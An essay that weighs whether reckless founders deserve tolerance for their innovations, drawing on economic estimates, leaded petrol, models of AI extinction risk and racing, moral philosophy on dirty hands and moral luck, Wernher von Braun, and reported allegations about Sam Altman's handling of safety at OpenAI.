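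Nordhaus estimated this from data on American business as a whole. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its price the same and take the saving as profit, or it can cut the price. If companies mostly kept their savings, profits would rise well above the normal return on capital whenever productivity grew quickly. Nordhaus found only a small effect of this kind and concluded that innovators at first kept about 7% of what they saved. He judged that this share then shrank by about a fifth each year as others caught up. If an invention saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the eleventh, while the $100 saving continues. Over time, with later years given less weight, the innovator's share of the total saving is roughly 2.2%.

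Nordhaus relied on market prices, so his estimate leaves out harms that have no price. A factory that makes cheaper paint by dumping its waste in a river looks more productive in his data because it doesn't pay for the damage. His estimate also covers the full value of each innovation, whereas a founder deserves credit only for making it arrive sooner. And it is an average over all innovators, most of whom presumably broke no laws. The estimate shows that innovation is usually a good deal for customers, but we can't use it to excuse a particular founder without knowing how much that founder harmed outsiders.

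### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere warned GM that the compound was dangerous, and that the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. GM still began selling leaded petrol in February 1923.

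The chemical company DuPont made the additive. Irénée du Pont wrote that the company should treat the work "like a war order", because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition". By Kovarik's count, at least 19 workers died at plants run by GM, DuPont and Standard Oil, some of them after going violently insane. Midgley told reporters that the workers had failed to follow instructions, and he poured the additive over his hands to show that it was safe.

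The rush to sell leaded petrol would have benefited the public a lot if nothing else could have stopped engines knocking. Midgley told chemists in 1925 that, as far as science knew, only tetraethyl lead would stop it. But three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking, and the head of Standard Oil privately rated benzene blends as equal or superior to leaded petrol. Lead cost only about a penny per gallon treated, though, and GM thought it could make more money from it. Kovarik's evidence makes it hard to accept some historians' view that the modern car depended on lead, although it doesn't prove that the alternatives would have been as cheap on the same scale.

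Children bore much of the harm that came with the saving from leaded petrol. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that a survey between 1976 and 1980 found more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 99.8% of young American children, above the 3.5 at which the United States now intervenes. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of living Americans by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. In Nordhaus's figures, cheaper high-performance fuel would count as a gain, but nobody would attribute a slightly less capable workforce to leaded petrol.

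A short delay for testing might not have prevented this. Government-appointed experts studied people who worked around leaded petrol, saw few signs of poisoning, and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that widespread use might be more hazardous and asked for the research to continue, but independent research stalled for about 40 years while the industry paid for most of the work on lead and health. By then nearly all American petrol contained lead, which the country did not eliminate from petrol until 1986.

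Horowitz and Danco's "lesson of Uber" is that everyday use gives a company a right to operate. That reasoning would also have favoured leaded petrol, which motorists liked for its extra power and kept buying.

### How much risk a head start can justify

A simple rule helps when the possible harm is large but uncertain. A head start of *T* years worth *B* a year brings a benefit of *B* × *T*. If getting it adds a chance *p* of losing something worth *V*, the average cost is *p* × *V*. The gamble is worthwhile on average only if the benefit is larger than the cost, which means that:

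*p* < *BT* / *V*

A three-year head start worth $10 billion a year is worth $30 billion in total. If the possible loss is $3 trillion, the limit is $30 billion divided by $3 trillion, or 1%. If the head start is only one year, the limit falls to a third of 1%.

Only the risk that a reckless leader adds should count against them. If a careful rival would have run a 2% risk of the same disaster and the reckless leader runs 2.5%, the leader has added half a percentage point. Defenders of reckless founders can fairly insist on this, because critics likewise credit a founder only with how much sooner the technology arrived. But a 0.5% risk is very difficult to tell from a 2% risk in something nobody has built before, and an overconfident leader will tend to guess too low.

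The leader's own limit may also differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose the company keeps 2% of the $30 billion benefit ($600 million), in line with Nordhaus's estimate. If the company is worth $10 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, and outsiders would bear the other $2,990 billion of the loss. The owners would then come out ahead on average at any risk below 6%, which is six times the limit for society as a whole. A company worth $100 billion would have a limit of 0.6%, making it a little too cautious. Innovators' small share of the benefits therefore doesn't mean that they take too few risks, because they may bear an even smaller share of the losses.

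Averages are a good guide when society can recover from a loss. If 50 projects each add $30 billion and run a 1% risk of losing $3 trillion, their gains and expected losses both total $1.5 trillion, so they break even on average. There is a 39% chance of at least one disaster, but if the world can recover, gains from the other projects help offset the loss. If the first disaster instead wipes out humanity, there are no later projects, and *V* has to include all the good that people would have done afterwards.

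### When the loss is permanent

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a risk of extinction every year it runs. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth running the AI. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so it is best to switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he made up these risks for illustration, but few people could say with confidence which is closer to the truth.

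As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How long to run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction therefore depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, without limit, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. That makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. The best choice is then to stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

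Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble on the day AI arrives. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting, compared with never building the AI at all:

| What the AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

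If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of dying. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they offset it with more years of life, which don't lose value in the model as money does.

A reckless leader can't use these limits to justify the risk, though, because somebody else would probably build the AI later. If a more careful developer would have delivered the same AI after a three-year delay, with no risk of extinction, the 7.1% limit falls to about 0.8% and the 30% limit to about 2%, under Jones's assumptions with γ at 2. A 30% risk might be defensible if the alternative were giving up longer lives forever, but not if it were waiting three years for them.

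Waiting also keeps more choices open, because people can adopt a technology later but can't undo an extinction. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a powerful technology can be best when some of its harms are irreversible.

### The case for hurrying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that waiting is deadly too, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for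 any risk below 97%.

That figure assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. The answer is far less extreme when Bostrom lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. In his basic timing model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, so waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk is 20% now and halves every year. The best time to launch is then in about 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. Waiting until then would give people about 1,270 more years on average, compared with 1,120 if the launch were immediate. A leader who launched immediately would therefore be making a mistake, even in a model that puts enormous value on launching soon.

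In the same example, a leader who expects to live only ten more years instead of 40, and cares only about living longer, should want to launch after eight months, at a risk of about 12.5%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly warns that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict, arguing that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed, while the young and comfortable have more to lose. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for hurrying. A reckless founder could appeal to this argument, but founders of large technology companies are seldom poor, and a ten-year-old might reasonably object to bearing a risk chosen to suit someone else.

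Bostrom also considers only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations should wait longer, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the AI is nearly ready, then pause for months or perhaps a few years, because researchers can learn much more about safety once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work towards less scrupulous developers. He finds it relatively attractive for a company that is ahead to use its lead to take extra precautions, which requires a leader willing to give up an advantage.

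### One optimist is enough

A cautious leader achieves little by pausing if somebody else goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even when everyone involved wants what is best for the world.

Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to release the same system. Releasing it would do harm, with a true value of −1, but none of them knows this. Each company estimates the value independently, with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A company releases the system if its estimate is above zero, which happens only if it overestimates the value by more than 1. Each company has about a 16% chance of doing this. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 58%.

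Now suppose one of the five has an overconfident leader who overrates the release by 1 on average. That company's estimates centre on zero, so it goes ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one company does rises to 75%. If the companies voted and kept to the result, the danger would almost disappear:

| Situation | Chance of release if any company can act | Chance if a majority must agree |
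|---|---|---|
| Harmful release (−1), five unbiased companies | 58% | 3% |
| Harmful release (−1), one overconfident leader | 75% | 7% |
| Beneficial release (+1), five unbiased companies | Over 99.9% | 97% |

In 1859, Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia, as many other people could have done. He reportedly thought they "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

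*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that unilateral action is mostly beneficial, and Bostrom and his co-authors concede that mavericks have often been responsible for progress. But they think survivorship bias may make mavericks look better than they are, and suggest that earlier societies were so deferential to authority that a little more unilateral action helped them.

The same arithmetic shows when there is a case for letting mavericks act alone. If good and bad releases matter equally and the five companies are unbiased, letting any one company act beats a vote only if good ideas outnumber bad ones by about 18 to one. But if all five underrate new ideas by 1, a vote would block half of the releases worth +1, while 97% of them would get through if any one company could act. Taxi owners voting on ride-hailing might well have had this bias, but companies competing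 to sell a product seem less likely to be too pessimistic about it.

The calculation assumes that the companies make independent mistakes. Companies that read the same research will share some mistakes, and if they shared all of them, the chance of a harmful release would be only 16%. The problem is also milder when somebody can reverse the decision by withdrawing a bad product.

### Racing to be first

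The five companies so far have wanted the same thing, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team wants to win. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how safe to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

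How hard the teams race also depends on μ, how widely their abilities vary, and *e*, how much they mind losing. Cutting corners wins fewer races when abilities vary widely, so teams have less reason to do it. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how able it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* multiplied by the safety level *s*, because victory is worthless if the AI fails. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made disaster more likely. Each team keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. The risk of disaster is then:

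1 − *s* = 1 − μ/(*en*)

If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Because the teams have all made the same cuts, each has the same chance of winning as if nobody had made any, but they and everybody else face the extra danger.

If the teams are half as hostile, meaning they mind losing half as much, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Surprisingly, more information raises the risk. If the teams know their own abilities, or everyone's, the risk with μ and *e* at 1 rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners.

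These percentages depend heavily on Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that precautions never make the product better. In many industries, though, customers avoid dangerous products and regulators punish their makers. The teams also treat a disaster as no worse than winning nothing or, when *e* is 1, no worse than losing. If they considered a disaster as bad as success is good, the same reasoning would give no risk with two teams and a 60% risk with five. Five teams would all choose complete safety only if they considered a disaster at least four times as bad as success is good.

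Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team has the same attitude to losing and to disaster. Real leaders differ, and a leader who cares less about disaster will take fewer precautions and win more often than an equally able rival. Only the winner's precautions protect outsiders, so in a race their safety can depend on the leader who values it least.

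## Whether good results justify tolerating bad conduct

Suppose a leader brought forward a valuable technology, recklessness helped, and the gain was large enough to pass the break-even rule for risks to outsiders. The fourth premise in the defence of reckless founders is that other people should therefore tolerate that leader. But whether someone has done more good than harm is a judgement about the past, while a board or a court has to decide what to do next.

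### Newton's right to kill

Raskolnikov, the hero of Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, makes an extreme version of the argument. He tells a detective that if Newton's discoveries could have reached humanity only through the deaths of a dozen or a hundred people, Newton would have had the right, and even the duty, to "eliminate" them. He means an inner right to follow one's own conscience, not an official one, and it applies only when the crime is essential. Newton would still have had no right to murder people at random or steal every day in the market.

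Readers can reject Raskolnikov's argument and still value Newton's discoveries. They object to his claim that a benefit to humanity would give Newton the right to kill. A kidney might do far more good in a sick stranger's body than in yours, but the stranger may not cut it out of you. Newton could wrestle a manuscript away from somebody who was about to burn it, because that person would be doing wrong. But Raskolnikov would also let him kill people who have done nothing wrong, merely because their deaths would be useful.

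A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can reply that sparing those people lets others die. If Newton's physics eventually saved 10,000 lives, then refusing to sacrifice a hundred people for it means 9,900 more deaths. This is a serious objection to the view that it is better to let any number of people die than to kill one. But it works only if killing is the only way to get the discovery, and that was not true of Newton's discoveries. Gottfried Leibniz worked out calculus independently. The main obstacle to publishing Newton's theory of gravity was Newton himself, who did not write it up properly until the astronomer Edmond Halley persuaded him to.

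In the next exchange in Shmoop's *Crime and Punishment Full Text*, the detective, Porfiry, raises a more practical worry. He asks whether there are many of these extraordinary people, since it would be alarming if there were. Raskolnikov says they are extremely rare. But people who *think* they are extraordinary may be much more common. Suppose one person in a million is a Newton and one in a thousand sincerely believes they are. If everyone who believes it kills one person, a thousand people die for each real discovery. A consequentialist should therefore reject Raskolnikov's rule even while accepting his imaginary case. Raskolnikov himself has already murdered a pawnbroker and her sister, and he hid the stolen purse under a stone without looking inside.

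Raskolnikov also claims less than many defenders of founders do. He argues that a great man can be justified in committing a crime, but not that others must let him go unpunished. He says that the masses punish or hang such men, and act "quite justly" when they do, although a later generation may worship them.

### Hegel's great men

Hegel gave great men a role in history rather than a personal right to do wrong. Julius Caesar, one of the "world-historical individuals" in Hegel's *Philosophy of History*, fought to protect his position, honour and safety, and in doing so gave Rome the one-man rule that Hegel considered necessary. Hegel called this the "cunning of reason", in which selfish passions produce progress while individuals suffer, including the innocent people whom great men trample. The great men suffer too. Alexander died young, Caesar was murdered and Napoleon was exiled to St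 Helena.

Hegel's defence of Caesar conflicts with the claim that great leaders speed up history. He wrote that Caesar accomplished something "for which the time was ripe". If so, another general might soon have done the same, and Caesar deserves credit only for doing it slightly sooner. Hegel also recognised great men by what they had achieved, so a Roman senator watching Caesar march on the city couldn't have used the theory to tell him apart from any other ambitious general.

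A consequentialist can agree with Hegel that selfish people sometimes do a lot of good, and that it is a little silly to condemn Alexander for wanting fame. But Hegel thought particular people were mostly "of too trifling value" compared with the general purpose of history. A consequentialist counts each of them in full, and so asks whether Caesar could have achieved the same result with fewer deaths. Still, Hegel held that people are more than mere means to history's ends because they are capable of morality, and he thought a shepherd's conscience had infinite worth.

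### Gauguin and luck

In "Moral Luck", an essay reproduced on The Information Philosopher, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a painter called Gauguin who cares about his family's claims on him but leaves for Tahiti to pursue his art. (The real Gauguin abandoned a wife and five children, according to Prospect's *Everyday philosophy*.) The imagined painter doesn't yet know whether he has any genius, and Williams argues that only success can justify his choice. If he turns out to be a poor painter, he has no basis for thinking he was right to go.

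Gauguin could fail in two ways, and only one would prove him wrong. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he never learns whether he had the talent. If he paints for years and the pictures are bad, he was wrong about himself. Similarly, a founder is proved wrong if the machine never works, but not if the factory burns down.

Williams then looks for a moral rule that would have allowed Gauguin to leave. A rule that excuses great artists would not have helped, because nobody could know at the time whether he was one. A rule that excuses anyone *convinced* of being a great artist rewards self-delusion. If the conviction has to be reasonable, someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and Williams asks whether Gauguin should "consult professors of art". Founders are in a slightly better position, since an engineer can test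 a prototype battery long before anyone knows whether the company will succeed. But a board that excuses lying because the founder passionately believes in the mission rewards self-delusion in the same way.

Even if Gauguin succeeds, his family may still have good reason to reproach him. In *Gauguin's lucky escape*, Lang (2018) asks what his justification is worth in that case, and finds fault with six answers. If the value of the paintings justified him, it shouldn't matter whether he failed through injury or lack of talent, since there would be no great paintings either way. If personal fulfilment justified him, a bad painter who loved painting would be justified too. Whatever Williams meant, success may change how leaders can think of themselves without giving the people they harmed any reason to forgive them.

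Williams offers some support to defenders of difficult people. He writes that we have deep reasons to be grateful that not everyone follows morality. A gallery visitor can be glad that Gauguin went to Tahiti and still think he treated his wife badly and owed her money.

The consequentialist reply is that we should judge a gamble by the odds when someone takes it, not by how it turns out. Suppose Gauguin's art would be worth 100 if he succeeded, and leaving would do 10 worth of harm to his family. He should leave only if his chance of success is above 10%, and whether he actually succeeds doesn't change that. At 5%, leaving is wrong even if he becomes famous. This removes luck from the verdict, but somebody still has to estimate the chance. If Gauguin's chance is really 5% and he thinks it is 20%, he will leave when he should stay, and feel sure that the calculation justifies it.

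Williams also thought that utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, could say whether it was better that Gauguin left, but that this didn't explain why he should regard a failure of his own talent so differently from a shipwreck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams concluded that either moral value sometimes depends on luck or it isn't the supreme kind of value. People deciding whether to tolerate a founder don't have to resolve this dilemma, because they usually have to decide before the outcome is known, when they have only the odds and the founder's conduct to go on.

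### Dirty hands

In Anthony Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, Lady Carbury admires the swindling financier Melmotte. She says that a man who can create something great just by making people believe in it is a benefactor, even if he ruins hundreds, and that "One cannot measure such men by the ordinary rule." *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts her with philosophers who agree that leaders must sometimes do evil but insist on calling it evil.

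Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) gives the best-known version of this view. He imagines a politician who has always condemned torture and wins office promising to end a colonial war. The police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to explode within a day. The politician orders the torture. Walzer thinks this may be exactly the right thing to do, but that it still makes the politician guilty of a moral crime. He calls this having dirty hands, and thinks a good person in the politician's position would know he was guilty.

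In a milder example, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local boss. Walzer wants the candidate to make the deal, but only because this candidate has scruples about it. Someone who feels no reluctance will make the same deal when much less is at stake.

Walzer thinks feeling bad isn't enough, because leaders who only have to suffer inwardly can decide for themselves how much to suffer. He prefers to compare dirty hands with civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law for a good cause and accept the punishment. Ideally, we would honour the politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad. But he thinks hardly anyone can punish a politician who acts for the state. Founders are easier to punish, since courts can fine them and boards can fire them.

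Walzer's argument also gives founders less licence to do wrong than it gives politicians. A politician who refuses to do anything wrong may be failing the voters who elected him to protect them. Founders have no such duty from voters, and a company can usually launch a product later or not at all. By 2004 Walzer had become much stricter, holding that dirty hands were permissible only when the survival of a whole community was at stake, a condition that almost no commercial product would meet.

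Consequentialists reject Walzer's idea that a politician can make the correct choice and still be guilty of wrongdoing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kai Nielsen argues that a leader facing two evils should choose the lesser one and does nothing wrong by choosing it. In his view, the leader will feel guilty without being guilty. Other consequentialists add that these feelings are useful because they stop people from breaking good rules too readily.

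Walzer answers that guilt soon stops being useful if people believe its only point is to be useful. He gives the example of a firing squad in which some rifles contain blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If a soldier thinks the execution is right, the blanks spare him needless distress. If he believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason, we would think less of him for taking comfort in the blanks.

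The two sides disagree more about guilt than about penalties. Walzer would punish a leader with dirty hands because the leader did something wrong. A consequentialist might impose the same penalty because people who expect to be punished for breaking a rule are less likely to break it for trivial reasons.

### Forgiving one founder and forgiving them all

How a board treats a reckless founder who has succeeded affects other founders, who will decide how to behave partly by looking at what happened to the last one. A board that considers only the case in front of it will nearly always find a reason to forgive, because the product exists and punishing the founder won't undo the harm.

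Suppose 100 founders are considering a shortcut that does 10 units of harm to other people. For five of them, who are unusually able, the shortcut adds 100 units of benefit. For the other 95 it adds nothing. Each of the able founders does 90 units more good than harm, so forgiving any one of them seems reasonable. The total depends on who copies them:

| Who takes the shortcut | Benefit | Harm | Total |
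|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five able founders | 500 | 50 | +450 |
| The five and 45 imitators | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| All 100 | 500 | 1,000 | −500 |

The imitators share the able founders' vices but not their ability. Forgiving only founders who succeed works poorly on these imitators, because it removes most of the deterrent for those who most overrate their chances. Suppose the penalty for a shortcut is $10 million, and only founders who fail have to pay it. A realist with a 5% chance of success expects to pay $9.5 million on average. An equally weak founder who thinks the chance is 80% expects to pay only $2 million.

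Walzer makes a similar point about politicians at the end of his essay. He suggests that we might hear fewer lies if we could "deny power and glory to the greatest liars". He makes an exception for a lucky few whose achievements are so extraordinary that people forget the lies, but every ambitious liar can hope to be one of them.

Strict punishment can also do harm. If it stops all 100 founders from taking the shortcut, society avoids the loss of 500 in the last row. But suppose it also frightens 17 harmless eccentrics, who would have broken no important rule, into giving up companies that would each have been worth 30. Society then loses 510, slightly more than if everyone had been left to do as they like. Defenders of reckless founders are right to worry about this. How many eccentrics would give up depends largely on what we punish. A law against faking safety tests shouldn't worry someone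 who is merely rude or stubborn, but a vague demand that founders behave responsibly might.

Penalties can also be too high when innovators keep little of the value they create. If they keep only about 2% of it, as Nordhaus estimated, an able founder in this example gains about 2 units from the shortcut. A penalty of 10, equal to the harm, would stop even the five founders whose shortcuts do more good than harm. Forgiving everyone would keep those benefits, but it would also bring in the imitators. If the rule is bad, as some taxi rules were, it makes more sense to repeal it for everybody. If the rule is good, society can reward the invention with a prize or a patent and still penalise the harm.

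All these numbers are invented, and nobody can tell from one career how many imitators it inspired. White's account of Adam Neumann shows that investors sometimes reward a founder after a spectacular failure, but it doesn't measure how many other founders imitated him. Housman and Minor found that misconduct spread between workers in the same team, which makes imitation plausible, although founders learn about each other from the news rather than by working together. There is little doubt that tolerating reckless founders encourages others to imitate them, but it is hard to say how much.

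### What tolerance can mean

People argue about whether to tolerate a founder as if there were one decision to make. There are at least six, and good results support some of them much better than others:

| Form of tolerance | Can people refuse it and still benefit from the work? | What it gives the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product | Only if someone else offers it | Usually money |
| Praising the leader | Yes, by praising the work instead | Reputation |
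| Investing in the leader | Yes, except for work that still needs the money | Means to start something new |
| Working for the leader | Often, if another company can use the same skills | Talent |
| Keeping the leader in post | Yes, if someone else can now run the company | Power to do it again |
| Exempting the leader from the law | Usually | Protection from the consequences |

Using the product is the easiest form of tolerance to defend. Newton's bad treatment of Leibniz is no reason to give up calculus, since using a freely available idea does nothing for the person who had it. Buying an Uber ride is a little different because some of the money goes to the company's owners, but a passenger who needs to get home isn't endorsing everything the company did.

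When people decide whether to invest in a leader, work for them or keep them in their job, past success matters only as evidence of what the leader will do next, because the decision can affect only the future. People can reach different answers to these questions, as Uber's investors did when they forced Kalanick out but kept their shares. An investor who backs his new company is betting that his talent will help it and accepting the risk that he'll behave as he did before.

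Past success is a very weak reason to exempt someone from the law. A fine doesn't undo an invention or stop a founder from working. Prison makes it harder to continue the work, so a defender might argue for a lighter sentence when a project would collapse without its leader. But that argument could justify changing only the form and timing of the penalty, not waiving it.

A defender could object that it is unfair to accept a founder's work and then punish the founder for how they did it. If founders expect this, some may never start a company. The objection is strong when a board quietly encouraged the conduct and punishes the founder only once the company is safe. It is much weaker when everyone knew the rules in advance, because the founder chose to break them knowing the penalty.

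### Wernher von Braun

Wernher von Braun had dreamed of space travel since his teens, and in 1932 the German army offered to pay for his doctoral research if he worked on rockets in secret. He became technical director of the V-2, the missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. Neufeld reports in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis* that von Braun joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and became an SS officer in 1940, apparently more to protect his career and his project than out of conviction.

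After British bombers hit Wernher von Braun's research centre in August 1943, Hitler and Himmler moved V-2 production into tunnels, where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp did much of the work. The Mittelbau-Dora Concentration Camp Memorial says that one third of the camp's more than 60,000 inmates died, though some inmates worked on aircraft factories and fuel plants, not missiles. Liberation Route Europe says that more than 200 prisoners were publicly hanged on suspicion of sabotage.

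Von Braun did not decide to use slave labour, but he knew about it and later denied it, according to White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020). He visited the V-2 factory's tunnels about a dozen times. In a letter of 15 August 1944, he described going to the Buchenwald camp to find prisoners with technical skills and arranging with its commandant to transfer them to the factory.

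Von Braun's former colleague Ernst Stuhlinger and the historian Michael Neufeld argue about this letter in *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003). Stuhlinger says that von Braun wanted to get the French physicist Charles Sadron and other scientists into better conditions. In the letter, von Braun does ask for privileges for Sadron, but he explains that they might make Sadron readier to work independently. Sadron refused to join the project, and later recalled that von Braun had been almost generous to him. Neufeld replies that someone can mean well and still share responsibility for a crime. In Air & Space's *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, he accepts that von Braun could have done little to help the prisoners, but points out that he saw the conditions and went on working for the programme "day and night".

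Von Braun surrendered to the US Army in May 1945 and was in the United States by September. The first guidelines for such specialists covered "seizing, holding, using, and returning" them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. The plan soon changed to permanent immigration, and the military did what it could to whitewash the recruits' pasts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the U.S. Government Brought Nazi Scientists to America*. Intelligence reports from 1945 had warned officials about the team's arrogance and duplicity, according to Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*. The United States also left the engineers out of its 1947 trial over the camp, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Von Braun went on to lead the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts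 to the Moon.

The Army could use the V-2's technology without doing von Braun any favours, because it had captured missiles and documents as well as people. Whether it should have employed him is harder to judge. American companies and laboratories were already making progress with rockets, and We Are The Mighty, citing the Smithsonian Institution, describes German expertise as one of several things that sped up the work. But the Soviet Union was also recruiting German specialists, and might have gained his skills if the Army had turned him away. That was a serious reason to employ him in 1945, and the early guidelines would have allowed the Army to do so without promising him a new life.

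Sparing von Braun any investigation is much harder to justify. A defender can fairly say that the Army thought it had to hide the engineers' records to keep them in the country, which made it hard to both use their work and punish them. If a court had jailed von Braun for ten years in 1947, the United States would also have lost his help with most of the work that put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958, though he would have been free in time for the Moon programme. Or the court might have acquitted him, or given him a shorter sentence because he had so little power over the camps.

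Being hard to replace protected von Braun twice. When the Gestapo arrested him in March 1944, his military superior and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, got him released by testifying that the V-2 programme could not do without him. A little over a year later, the Americans overlooked the same programme's crimes because they wanted his skills. An ambitious engineer working for a brutal government could reasonably conclude that being indispensable would protect them better than being innocent.

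American officials could have claimed to have dirty hands, since they recruited von Braun in the face of a real danger. But in Walzer's account, people with dirty hands admit what they have done and accept some penalty for it. The Army instead classified von Braun's SS rank. When a West German court questioned him about the camp in February 1969, he denied any personal responsibility. Five months later his rocket took Apollo 11 to the Moon, and the United States had won the race. The government could have opened his file then, while he was alive to answer for it. He died in 1977, and most people first learned in 1984 that he had been in the SS.

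## The record of the leaders of frontier AI companies

The fifth premise is that the argument for tolerating reckless leaders applies to frontier AI. A good place to start testing it is the case of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, because his colleagues wrote down their complaints at length. Unlike the people who protected Wernher von Braun, who thought that nobody could replace him, OpenAI's directors tried to replace Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. His main rivals also have records to answer for: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs xAI.

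### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

Altman, Musk, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, and it could fire the chief executive. By the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, no longer thought Altman should have his "finger on the button".

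Most of what outsiders know about the complaints comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people and read two sets of private papers. One set contained about 70 pages of messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had sent to fellow directors. The other, more than 200 pages long, included notes that Amodei kept while leading safety work at OpenAI, before he left to co-found Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz found no single damning document. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

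Several of the allegations concern safety. Farrow and Marantz report that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. The next year, according to Sutskever's memos, Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that another model didn't need safety approval, citing the company's top lawyer. The lawyer told her he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI says this was "not a big deal".

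OpenAI also promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said the team got 1–2%. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better chips for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Amodei's notes describe an earlier quarrel with Altman. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work), OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. In 2019 Amodei found a clause in an investment deal that let Microsoft block any merger, which he thought made the promise meaningless. By his account, Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

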